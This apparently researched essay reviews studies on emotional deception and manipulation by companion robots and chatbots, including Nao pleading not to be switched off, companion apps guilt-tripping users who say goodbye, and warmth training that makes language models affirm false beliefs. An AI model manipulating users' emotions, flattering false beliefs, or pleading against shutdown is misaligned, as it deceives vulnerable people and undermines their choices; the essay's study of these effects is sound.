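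Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in other ways. The lie spared a sick woman grief, whereas the robot's complaint left another employee to do its work. Secret filming would anger most guests even if the camera were on a shelf instead of a robot. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that people may have disliked the feigned pain partly because of its result. People might have been less critical of a robot that claimed to be worried about someone's stomach. Opinions also varied widely within each group.

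People also differed in whom they blamed. About eight in ten of those who read about the filming said that someone other than the robot had also been deceptive, usually the owner or manager of the house. About three-quarters of those who read about the robot that complained of being sore named nobody else, although the robot can't have decided for itself to complain. If people react the same way to companion robots, a company that writes false expressions of feeling may escape much of the blame for them.

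### Fourteen people and an expressive Pepper

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested whether displays of emotion by a real robot, rather than one in a story, would mislead older people or make them attached to it. They took the humanoid robot Pepper to two retirement villages and analysed results from 14 people aged 61 to 90. Twice a week for four weeks, each person spent five to eight minutes listening to Pepper talk about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds.

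Ten participants met an emotive Pepper for half of their eight sessions and a neutral one for the other half, in varying order. The other four met only the neutral version. When the emotive version was "happy", it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger gestures. When it was "sad", it did the opposite. A hidden operator decided when the robot should carry on, because its speech recognition wasn't good enough.

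The researchers reasoned that people who were deceived would rate the emotive robot as, for example, more intelligent or more like a social being. The ten who met both versions gave them similar ratings on every scale. As a group, these ten saw Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did, but this was the only such difference on 13 scales, and it barely reached statistical significance. If the scales were unrelated, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck would be about 50%.

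Attachment was mostly low to medium and didn't grow over the four weeks. Two people were highly attached from the first measurement on, and both had met the emotive robot. After the sessions, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said it had, but all three found this acceptable because they thought the robot would otherwise have been too machine-like. Most of the others said it hadn't deceived them because they knew it was a machine.

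Most people said no, which is reassuring, but we can't learn much from their answers because anyone the robot had completely deceived would also have said no. The three who said yes had evidently noticed that the robot was only displaying a feeling.

The experiment was also a mild test of deception. Pepper was giving a lecture, and people had little reason to think it was concerned about them. If they mentioned a bad experience on their travels, it was scripted to say "Sorry to hear that" and continue. Thirteen of the 14 participants had a partner and said they weren't lonely. The results suggest that a cheerful tone of voice doesn't fool most healthy older people, but the experiment didn't test what would happen if a robot told a lonely widow every evening that it had missed her.

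### When the person's view changes

Step 3 is better supported in the case of dementia. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies covering 558 people with the condition. Participants often treated robots as living things. One, who had never seen a robot cat jump, asked whether it was injured. When a baby robot called Hiro started to cry, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy, and another participant said sadly that she couldn't breastfeed it.

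People without dementia also name their robots and feel sorry for them, so none of this proves deception. One participant, plainly joking, said that a robot cat had two broken legs and added, "Good job it's not real!" But another participant knew on some days that a robot cat was a machine and on others took it for a real cat, especially when it purred and seemed to breathe. Carers in another study said that most residents understood that their robot pets weren't alive, but that this often changed when the pets moved.

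Wang and colleagues explain the changes by distinguishing a quick, automatic process, which takes purring as a sign of life, from a slower one, which may then correct that impression. In someone with dementia, the correction may happen one day but not the next. They argue that deception becomes a problem when a person is no longer choosing to set aside her disbelief and doesn't know that she has done so. Because her understanding can change, it is a mistake to rely on asking her only once whether she understands what the robot is.

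Carers can also produce the false belief themselves. In one hospital study, staff showed Paro to a man called Max and explained that it was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. But he also heard, "I think it likes you." Max eventually said that it liked him too, and cheered. In another study, staff and an experimenter treated Hiro like a human baby when they brought it into people's rooms. Only seven of the 26 studies describe how the robot was introduced, and none reports that researchers explained to participants afterwards what it was.

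Wang and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence comes from carers and researchers, who had to guess what participants believed. This is a serious gap because a woman rocking a robot may look the same to an observer whether she is playing or thinks it is her child.

### Joint pretence

One defence of emotional displays is that the person is playing along. Nobody accuses a puppeteer of deception when the puppet weeps, because the audience knows there is a hand inside. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, makes a similar comparison with stage magic, in which the magician and spectators create the illusion together. Sweeney's view of the robot as a fictional character also fits this defence. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, some residents seemed to choose whether to play with a robot as a cat or talk about it as a machine.

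This defence works well for a robot cat but less well for a robot that talks. Everything a puppet says is part of the show, but a companion robot might tell a woman in one breath that it has been thinking about her stomach ache and that it has told her daughter about it. She is meant to take the first part as play and the second as fact, but she can't tell which is which from the robot's voice. She may miss something important if she treats both as play, and if she treats both as fact, the robot has deceived her. The comparison is also weaker because a puppet show ends and nobody relies on a puppet to manage their pills.

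Pretence fails when only one side is pretending. If a carer knows that Hiro is a robot but the resident thinks it is a baby, the carer is deceiving the resident. The participant who took his robot for a real cat on some days could join in the pretence one day and be deceived by it the next. Robots can't be relied on to detect the change and may go on purring as before.

### Benefit to the person

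A carer might reply that the resident is happier with the baby. Families already reason this way. Wang and colleagues mention a man whose wife, who had dementia, became upset every time he said goodbye, so he started telling her he was going shopping. Few people would blame him. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some well-meant deceptions, such as placebos, can leave people better off.

But the husband could see his wife's face as he told her the story, and stop if it began to distress her. A robot's display runs all day, usually in much the same way for every resident, and it can also cause distress. Some people became upset when a robot cat meowed as if it wanted something they couldn't give. One resident screamed and went looking for her robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and change its battery.

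Anyone defending the deception must also show that the benefit comes from the false belief. In one study, people with mild dementia chose to treat Paro as a real seal while knowing that it was a robot. If they could enjoy it that way, deceiving them would have added nothing. The case for deception is stronger when someone takes comfort in the seal only because she thinks it is alive, but the evidence of benefit is weak. Most of the 26 studies report better moods or more conversation, but only nine measured changes quantitatively, and several of those found no statistically significant improvement in well-being or symptoms.

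Wang and colleagues would allow a deceptive robot if its benefits greatly outweighed the risks, but they leave open who should make that judgement. Care staff have an interest in concluding that the robot does a resident good, because a quiet resident is easier to look after. Arkin, in Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, asks whether even good intentions towards dementia patients justify giving a robot the capacity to deceive. The worry is reasonable, because a care home with a robot that can calm residents with a falsehood may soon find other uses for that ability.

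### Consent after disclosure

The remaining defence is that a person can agree to the display once she has been told what it is. ElliQ's maker already promises to be open about the robot's nature, and a woman who has been told that it feels nothing could surely decide for herself whether she wants it to say it missed her.

Berzuk and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars at the University of Manitoba, doubt that disclosure is enough. In medicine and research, consent requires people to understand what they have been told. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal", for example, may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. Berzuk and colleagues think consent to a social robot depends on congruence, a match between how the person understands the robot and what it is, and on autonomy, which the person loses if the robot's influence determines their decision.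 Disclosure may improve the person's understanding, but it doesn't remove their social instincts. In one experiment the group cites, people knew they could stop a dull task whenever they liked, yet almost half obeyed when a robot urged them to continue.

Their argument works less well against the response itself. People who buy a ticket for a horror film know that it will frighten them and that they won't be able to help it, yet their consent is valid. The woman could also agree to feel touched by a machine. Her consent becomes doubtful when the feeling affects choices she never agreed to let it influence, such as whether to renew a subscription or tell the robot about her will. Berzuk and colleagues compare companies that sell social robots to bars, which have a legal duty to protect customers whose judgement they profit from impairing. By that comparison, a company would have to do more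 than print a notice on the box.

Disclosure works quite well for hidden abilities. Once the woman knows about the camera in the side of the robot's head, it is no longer hidden, and she can leave the room or refuse to have the robot. But if somebody tells her that the robot doesn't worry, it will still sound just as worried the next morning, and she has to remember the disclosure and apply it every time it sounds worried.

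Dementia makes this difficult. If she agrees on a good day, she may have no idea that she agreed to anything when she hears the robot on a bad day. Her daughter could sign for her, but then it is her daughter who has understood the terms. Berzuk and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot for autistic children, where parents who need the service must either accept the company's entire contract or go without.

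Someone could decide in advance, while she still understands the question, whether she would accept such a deception. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) surveyed 825 American adults, whose average age was 64. They asked them to imagine having dementia and to rate how comfortable they would be if their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human. About 69% said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable. Women were less comfortable with the idea than men, and people confident with computers were more comfortable with it.

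Believing that a robot cares is a smaller mistake than believing that it is human, so people might object to it less. Most respondents were also imagining a condition they didn't have. Still, the survey is a reason for carers not to assume that a person would have agreed, and the three in ten who were comfortable are a reason to ask. The 82-year-old woman can still answer for herself, so her daughter could ask her now and write the answer down. But if she said no, and five years later was calm only when she believed that the robot loved her, her daughter would have to choose between her mother's earlier wishes and her present comfort.

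## When sympathetic language becomes manipulation

A robot can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Suppose the 82-year-old woman's robot correctly mentions one evening that it is the anniversary of her husband's death, then asks whether she would like to switch from the monthly plan to the yearly one. She knows the robot feels nothing. But the company picked this evening because grieving customers are more likely to agree, and the anniversary has no bearing on whether the yearly plan is better value.

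A falsehood can be harmless. If a user asks the robot to play a sea captain and it complains about the weather off Cape Horn, almost nothing it says is true, but it isn't trying to get her to do anything. Deception is about what a person comes to believe, while manipulation is about how someone gets her to act. A robot that claimed it would be lonely if she cancelled would be both deceiving and manipulating her.

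### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposals into three groups. Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, for example, define it as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. That fits the anniversary offer but not a guilt trip or a teenager nagging for a new phone, because in those cases the target usually knows what is going on.

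Others see manipulation as trickery, which can produce inappropriate emotions as well as false beliefs. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Nagging is also hard for this view to explain, since it can wear down a parent who has no false beliefs. Still others see manipulation as pressure short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. This view covers nagging but not tricks that involve no pressure. A few philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover every case.

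Klenk's proposal is probably the most useful one for robots. He thinks people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person a good reason to go along. This allows appeals to emotion. If the woman's daughter sounded frightened on the phone, the robot can tell her so, because her daughter's fear is a reason to ring back.

Klenk's proposal also treats a company as manipulative if it keeps whichever phrases lengthen conversations, even without meaning to make anyone feel guilty. Some philosophers would say this isn't manipulation because nobody intended it, and others would call it manipulation only in a looser sense. Klenk's reason is that nobody took care over how the phrases worked. That seems right, since the customer is in the same position whether or not the company intended the effect, and the company could have checked for it.

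### From kind words to someone else's goal

The usual worry about sympathetic robots is that the robot's kind words make the woman feel close to it, so she stops checking what it tells her. Somebody could then use her trust to get her to make a choice that serves their own interests, such as buying a more expensive subscription.

Some evidence supports the early steps. People warmed to a robot that responded supportively to their stories, and students accepted wrong answers to puzzles from a robot dog that had kept them company. But no one in those experiments stood to gain from the participants' choices. Experiments on pleading robots and clingy chatbots come closer to the last step, and suggest that a machine can sometimes influence people without any closeness.

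### Telling manipulation from kindness

One way to tell whether sympathetic words are manipulative is to ask whose goal they serve. This can be hard to judge, because a company also profits when its robot is kind to customers for good reasons. It is easier when the two sides want different things. The woman may want to end a conversation, cancel her plan or spend the afternoon with a neighbour, while the company would like her to stay. If the robot becomes more affectionate at just those moments, its affection probably serves the company's goal.

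It also helps to imagine the robot explaining its reasons. If it said that it raised the yearly plan tonight because grieving people sign more readily, she would probably want to wait until morning. If it said that it mentioned the soup because the bowl had been full for two hours, she would have a better reason to eat. Baier similarly tests trust by whether it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on. But the test here has to be whether she would still accept the influence, not whether it would still work, because a guilt trip can succeed even with someone who sees through it.

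Finally, someone could check over several weeks whether the robot ever tells her things she doesn't want to hear. A robot designed only to please her won't mention that the milk has gone off, or that a doctor should look at her stomach. Unwelcome remarks alone don't rule out manipulation, because manipulators also use criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of tactics includes making someone feel bad about herself and then presenting the choice the manipulator wants as a way to feel better. The remarks that count in a robot's favour are useful to her and inconvenient for its maker, such as telling her she doesn't need the more expensive plan.

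### A robot that begged

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues tested whether people would give in to a robot's pleading. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator chose Nao's replies from a script. With some participants, Nao joked, talked about itself and claimed to be looking forward to its birthday, while with the others it kept strictly to the task.

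Over a loudspeaker, the experimenter then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, Nao cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on, compared with one of the other 42. Those who tried to switch Nao off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds if it had begged and less than 5 if it hadn't.

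The friendly chat made no significant difference to whether people left Nao on. People hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a businesslike robot begged, compared with 6 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed. So closeness added little to the effect of begging, at least over ten minutes. But people who had met the chatty Nao liked it more, and liking it more was associated with more stress after the choice.

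Some people left Nao on because they felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its wishes, but others were surprised, curious about what it would do next, or afraid of breaking something. They also lost nothing by leaving it on. The experiment therefore shows that a plea can change a small choice, but not that it would persuade a widow to keep paying for a robot she no longer wants. A company could easily test this by having its robot plead whenever a customer tried to cancel.

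A plea could also serve a better purpose. Briggs and Scheutz were interested in whether a robot's protest and distress could dissuade a person who wanted it to do something immoral. If a visitor told the kitchen robot to keep quiet while he went through the woman's purse, few people would mind if it protested. But it could shout for help without claiming to be frightened.

### A sad face on the pavement

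In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024) put 24 people in a virtual street with a delivery robot that needed help. Either the participant was blocking its way, it was stuck, or it couldn't reach the button at a crossing. Each person met three versions of the robot. One asked aloud for help, one showed an animated sad face, and one projected a simple video game onto the ground that people could play by helping.

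People helped in all but seven of the 216 encounters, but three of the 24 participants felt that the robot with the sad face was manipulating them. One thought it was "pretending to be pitiable", and another helped mainly to avoid looking at the face any longer. On average, participants liked the sad-faced robot more than the speaking one and found it warmer, but they rated it as less competent than both the speaking and playful robots. They also had less cognitive trust in it than in the playful robot, though not significantly less than in the speaking one.

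This was mild manipulation. The robot really did need help, so its sad face pointed to a good reason for helping, even though the robot felt no sadness. It would have been worse if the robot had looked just as miserable when it could have freed itself.

The speaking robot drew more complaints. Sixteen participants commented on its rudeness, and several felt that it was ordering them about, though it only told them what was wrong and what it needed, for example that it was stuck and needed a push. Such a request is open about its true reason, so feeling pushed around is a poor guide to whether someone is manipulating you. Designers who consider only how comfortable people feel may replace an honest request with a sad face.

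### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companies have more to gain from keeping people's attention on a commercial companion than on a stranded delivery robot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye, a moment when the user's goal and the company's plainly differ. All the experiments used text chat, so they are evidence about the language robots now use but not about robots themselves.

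Many people say goodbye to chatbots instead of closing the app. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had a language model play the user 200 times on each app. Each time, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. On PolyBuzz, 59% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, never used one. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37%, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

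The companies may not have planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters, so some of the clinginess may come from how someone wrote the character. But the companies could read the same replies and stop them, and Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

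| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Is surprised that they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

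The hint that there was one more thing to say kept people about six times as long as a plain farewell, and it made them no more likely to want to quit. The hint could also be true, since a chatbot can always produce another sentence. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to hold it against the app. The needy reply, which is closest to the simulated feeling that worries most critics, kept people for the shortest time of the five and put many of them off.

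People who heard the hint stayed because they were curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated this part with 1,160 people, those who got the hint were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale than those who got a plain farewell, but expected no more enjoyment from going on. Whether they had chatted for 5 minutes or 15 beforehand made no difference, so, as with Nao, the tactic didn't depend on building up a relationship.

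The more forceful replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to one of the five messages. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% were polite about it. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later, finding it hard to leave abruptly even though they knew Jessie was a machine.

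An extra minute and a half is a small loss, and these were paid participants talking to a stranger. The effect could be larger or smaller with a companion robot. The robot can turn its head to watch its owner leave the room, and she may have lived with it for years, so guilt might influence her more than it influenced the people who talked to Jessie. She may also have learned to ignore the robot. An experiment could test this by varying a robot's replies when its owner says goodnight and recording when she goes to bed.

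### Warm models and false beliefs

A company can also make its robot less useful to the woman without aiming any particular phrase at her. Many companion robots now speak through language models, and companies can train these models to sound warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that this training can make a model less likely to contradict people.

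The researchers had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations with more empathy and validation, while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with clear right answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was about 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model's reply offers sympathy and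 affirms the belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a more dangerous case. Most models will confirm that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might call it "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Three of the models, given the same training but with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warmth training seems to have made them less likely to give right answers they could still produce. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

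Nobody was trying to steer the users in this experiment, so it isn't a clear case of manipulation. But a model trained this way is more likely to fail the test of saying unwelcome things, especially to people who are sad. Suppose the woman miserably tells her robot that her heart pills are giving her a stomach ache and she is going to stop taking them. She needs it to say that it doesn't know, and that she should ring the doctor first. If the company trained it for warmth because warmth sells, and didn't check what else changed, she may get sympathy and agreement instead.

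All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle this better. The researchers tested written answers to quiz-like questions, not robots or long relationships, and they point out that messages combining sadness with a factual mistake may be rare in practice. They also don't think warmth has to reduce accuracy. Developers could reward both, or train models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

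### Influence for the person's own good

The influence described so far has mostly served someone other than the person being influenced, but some roboticists defend robots that would influence their owners for good ends. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin consider companion robots that would encourage people to feel more empathy and give to charity. In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner add the example of a robot that prompts its owner to stop smoking, though they admit that deliberately designing technology to change people's behaviour is "highly contentious".

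A nudge, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, is a subtle influence that leads people towards better choices without forcing them. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon tells them 90% survive than if she says 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that she has to phrase the odds one way or the other. Similarly, the robot has to mention either the soup or the biscuits first, so it may as well start with the soup.

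Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every deliberate use of it fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point well with the example of a crowded train, where you can't help bumping into people but aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Mentioning the soup first is surely fine, because the woman can still have biscuits and wouldn't mind learning why the robot did it.

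A good purpose doesn't excuse every method. Suppose a robot gets a woman to eat lunch by telling her that her daughter will be heartbroken if she doesn't, when her daughter would only be mildly concerned. Lunch is good for her, but the robot has made her feel more guilt than the situation deserves, and the same claim would work just as well on a day when she had already eaten next door. The robot could offer to warm some soup instead. Manipulation is easier to defend when nothing else will prevent a serious harm, but that is rarely the case with a missed lunch.

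A person's own earlier decisions can affect how objectionable it is to manipulate her. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would forgive the friend but wish he had found a more honest way. A robot's owner can remove most of the difficulty by giving instructions in advance. If she tells it to nag her about her exercises even when she grumbles, its nagging carries out her own plan, provided she can call it off. The robot would not be carrying out her plan if only her daughter had asked for the nagging.

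Charity is a harder case because a donation mainly benefits someone else. A robot that brought up a donation just after she talked about her husband would be using the same method as the one that sold her the yearly plan. The cause is better, but she has no more reason to give at that moment than at any other.

Calboli (2022) notes that many scholars want nudges to be transparent, so that people keep control of their decisions, and argues that robots raise new questions about how to achieve this. A talking robot can at least give its reasons, for instance that it is suggesting a walk because the user's doctor recommended one. That would expose many bad nudges, but it relies on the company to state its real reasons. A company that profits from long conversations can always say that they are good for lonely people, and this is hard to challenge because it is sometimes true. Someone who doesn't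 profit from the subscription, most obviously the user, should decide how much conversation is good for her.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and those that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Both bans have applied since February 2025, but only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They could well cover a robot that persuaded an 82-year-old to hand over her savings, but almost certainly not one that delayed her bedtime by a minute and a half.

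The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It usually is obvious with a robot on the kitchen table, and the people who apologised to Jessie already knew.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, also relies heavily on disclosure. A company must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be children to take a break. The law probably covers a talking robot that builds a relationship with its owner, because it defines companion chatbots broadly. But it does little about a companion that makes an adult feel guilty for leaving.

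China has addressed that problem more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would have forbidden companies to set "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Companies offering emotional companionship would also have had to provide an easy way to leave and not stop users from leaving. Under rules like these, a regulator could object to several of the farewells in the audit without showing that anyone came to serious harm.

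In the United States, much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. State attorneys general have since also sued OpenAI. These cases are mainly about safety, so the courts may decide little about sympathetic language that only wastes people's time or money.

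Lawsuits also depend on somebody feeling wronged. De Freitas and colleagues asked people who read the farewells how much the company behind each one deserved to be sued. On a 100-point scale, the average was 37 for the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm. The average was only 17 for the chatbot that said it had one more thing to say, the same as for a neutral goodbye, although that farewell had kept people longest.

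## Showing care without claiming to feel

Even if a robot never claimed to feel anything, it would still mislead people, because they also infer feelings from its greetings, gaze and face.

In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues call this a gap between what people expect of a robot and what it can do. In people, certain abilities go together. Anyone who asks "Hi, how are you?" can normally answer it too, so people assume that a robot that greets them this way can do the same. In 2020, when the chapter appeared, many such robots couldn't understand speech at all.

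A robot with a language model can now answer at length, but this has probably widened the gap between what it can talk about and what it can do. A robot that talks sensibly about falls may still be unable to help anyone up, or even to detect that someone is on the floor.

Looks also affect what people believe about a robot. Malle and colleagues report that arms and fingers lead people to think it can perceive and act, while eyelashes, skin and clothes lead them to think it has feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Some of these reactions are automatic. In one study, people worked out what a very humanlike robot would see from where it stood, even after researchers had told them it was a wax figure. They could have done this without believing the figure could see.

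### Roomba and Pepper

Malle and colleagues compare the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with the humanoid Pepper. The Roomba looks like an appliance and has one job. An owner who expects too much of it will soon see the dust it misses. Its makers also improved it gradually, for example by replacing coded beeps with recorded announcements, so owners only had to adjust their expectations slightly each time.

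The robot Pepper had gesturing arms, eyes that seemed to follow people, and marketing that mentioned an "emotional engine". According to Malle and colleagues, it had no internal model of emotion, only pre-written sentences meant to be cute or funny. They expect people to assume that Pepper understands them, perhaps tell it things they would otherwise keep private, and end up disappointed. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. A mistaken belief in a robot's sympathy is also worrying because it has no visible sign. Someone could talk to a robot about her late husband for months without finding out how little it understood.

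The remedy they call honest design comes from the German designer Dieter Rams, who held that a product shouldn't seem more powerful or valuable than it is. Restrained design means leaving out signals that raise expectations too high and giving the robot a limited role. They also recommend adding abilities in small steps and testing each one. Pepper's makers could have begun with a robot that followed people with its gaze, and made it more humanlike only if the gaze helped it recognise people and take turns in conversation.

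Trust can jump suddenly even when a robot improves in small steps. Malle and colleagues point out that as cars take over more of the driving, people at some point start to behave like passengers and may fall asleep, instead of paying slightly less attention with each improvement. Similarly, if the kitchen robot gradually improves from noticing half the missed lunches to noticing 90%, the woman's daughter could one day stop her midday calls altogether without having cut them back first.

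### A cat with a collar

*What Does a Meow Mean?* (Chi, Rébola and Malle, 2026) describes a fairly restrained robot for older people who live alone. It is an inexpensive robot cat fitted with a collar that has lights and a small screen. It can't talk. To remind its owner to take her medicine, it meows three times and shows a picture of pills.

The researchers showed clips of the cat to 315 people over 65 and asked what it might be trying to communicate. When the cat showed the pills, 62% understood the reminder if it also meowed, and 85% if it didn't. For the reminder to drink water, 47% understood with the meow and 67% without. Perhaps the meowing made people think the cat wanted something for itself. Purring was more successful, and at least 79% of each group understood that the cat was enjoying being stroked.

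The most catlike signals were good at conveying pleasure, which the robot doesn't feel, but they got in the way of the practical message. Even the best version of the medicine reminder failed with 15% of people, though they were watching a screen with nothing else to do. The robot also only partly avoids claiming to feel, because its collar shows a relieved cat's face when someone strokes it.

### Robots that state their limits

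A talking robot can tell people what it cannot do. Malle and colleagues think this is more promising than a manual, which few people will read, but they warn that such messages can interrupt what someone is doing or make them suspect that something has gone wrong.

Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, using a robot that guides visitors around a building but can't press lift buttons. They analysed answers from 364 people who had watched a 90-second video of it. In some versions, the robot only asked the visitor to press the button. In others, it added that it couldn't quite reach, and that it was a good thing the visitor was there. People who heard these remarks liked the robot more (3.77 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and were much clearer about what help it needed. They were also slightly more willing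 to use it, but their trust in it was no different.

This is encouraging for designers who fear that admitting a weakness will put people off. But the remarks were friendly as well as informative, so their friendliness may explain some of the liking. Admitting to having no arms is also easier than admitting to having no feelings, and a visitor can see that the robot has no arms.

### Three replies to a stomach ache

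At half past two, with her soup cold on the table, the 82-year-old woman tells her robot that her stomach hurts.

One robot lowers its voice and says, "Oh no, I'm so worried about you. I hate it when you're in pain." The woman it is talking to tells it not to worry, and it promises to be right there with her.

Another robot says, "Lunch not eaten. Please eat." She repeats that her stomach hurts. "Noted," it says.

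A robot could also tell her what it has noticed, what it will do and what it can't do. "Your soup has been there since noon, and now your stomach hurts," it says. "I can't tell what's causing it. Shall I ring your daughter, or ask you again at three?" She chooses three o'clock. "I'll ask you then," it says. "I can't hear you from the bedroom, so press your alarm button if it gets worse."

The effects in the table are guesses, since nobody seems to have tested these three replies against one another.

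| Reply | Is it true? | What she may infer | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | No, because the robot isn't worried and doesn't hate anything | It understands illness and will notice if she gets worse | Some comfort, but she may see less need to ring anyone |
| Curt | Yes, although "Noted" may only mean that it has stored a recording | Somebody will deal with it, or nobody minds | Irritation, and she may stop mentioning her symptoms |
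| Factual | Yes, provided that it asks at three and its calls get through | It will do what it said, and she has to call for help from the bedroom | A plan, though perhaps less immediate comfort |

The curt reply contains no false statement, but it could still leave her believing that a nurse will read the note. So avoiding claims of feeling isn't enough to make a reply honest. The factual reply would turn out to be false if the robot didn't ask at three o'clock, but she would find that out the same afternoon, whereas she has no way to check whether the robot was worried.

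The worried reply also changes the subject. She has a stomach ache, and within two sentences she is comforting the robot.

The factual reply is long for someone who is in pain or hard of hearing, so the robot may have to split it up. Malle and colleagues add that when a robot tailors an explanation to people, they may infer that it cares about them and understands their needs. The woman might infer this from accurate details about her soup. The mistake matters less if the robot does keep track of her meals, but she might still think it has medical knowledge, so it should say that it can't tell what is wrong.

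The robot doesn't need to state its limits every time, because people who talk to a robot dozens of times a day don't want to keep hearing that it is a machine. It should mention a limit when that limit affects what the user should do next, as its poor hearing does here.

A factual robot doesn't have to sound cold either. It could begin by saying, "That sounds miserable," which describes her stomach ache and is true whether or not the robot feels anything.

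### "I'm sorry", "I'm glad" and "I care"

Lim and Yalçin imagine a robot saying, "I'm sorry you had a bad day," and the person replying, "Do you really feel sorry?" That question is a good test for phrases that might imply feeling. If the robot could answer truthfully without taking back anything important, the phrase is probably harmless.

A robot can reasonably say "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that", because it is a polite way to ask someone to repeat herself, and she loses nothing if she learns that the robot feels no regret. "I'm so sorry about your husband" is much harder to justify, because it is meant to offer sympathy, and a truthful robot would have to admit, if asked, that it feels none. "I'm sorry to hear that" is between these two cases. Many people say it out of habit, but it made Seitz's chatbot seem much less authentic. The robot can usually leave it out. When it has made a mistake,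 it can say what went wrong and correct it.

A robot that says "I'm glad you ate" is telling a small untruth that is easy to avoid. It could instead say "You finished all of it today", which shows more attention because the robot can only say it truthfully after looking at the bowl.

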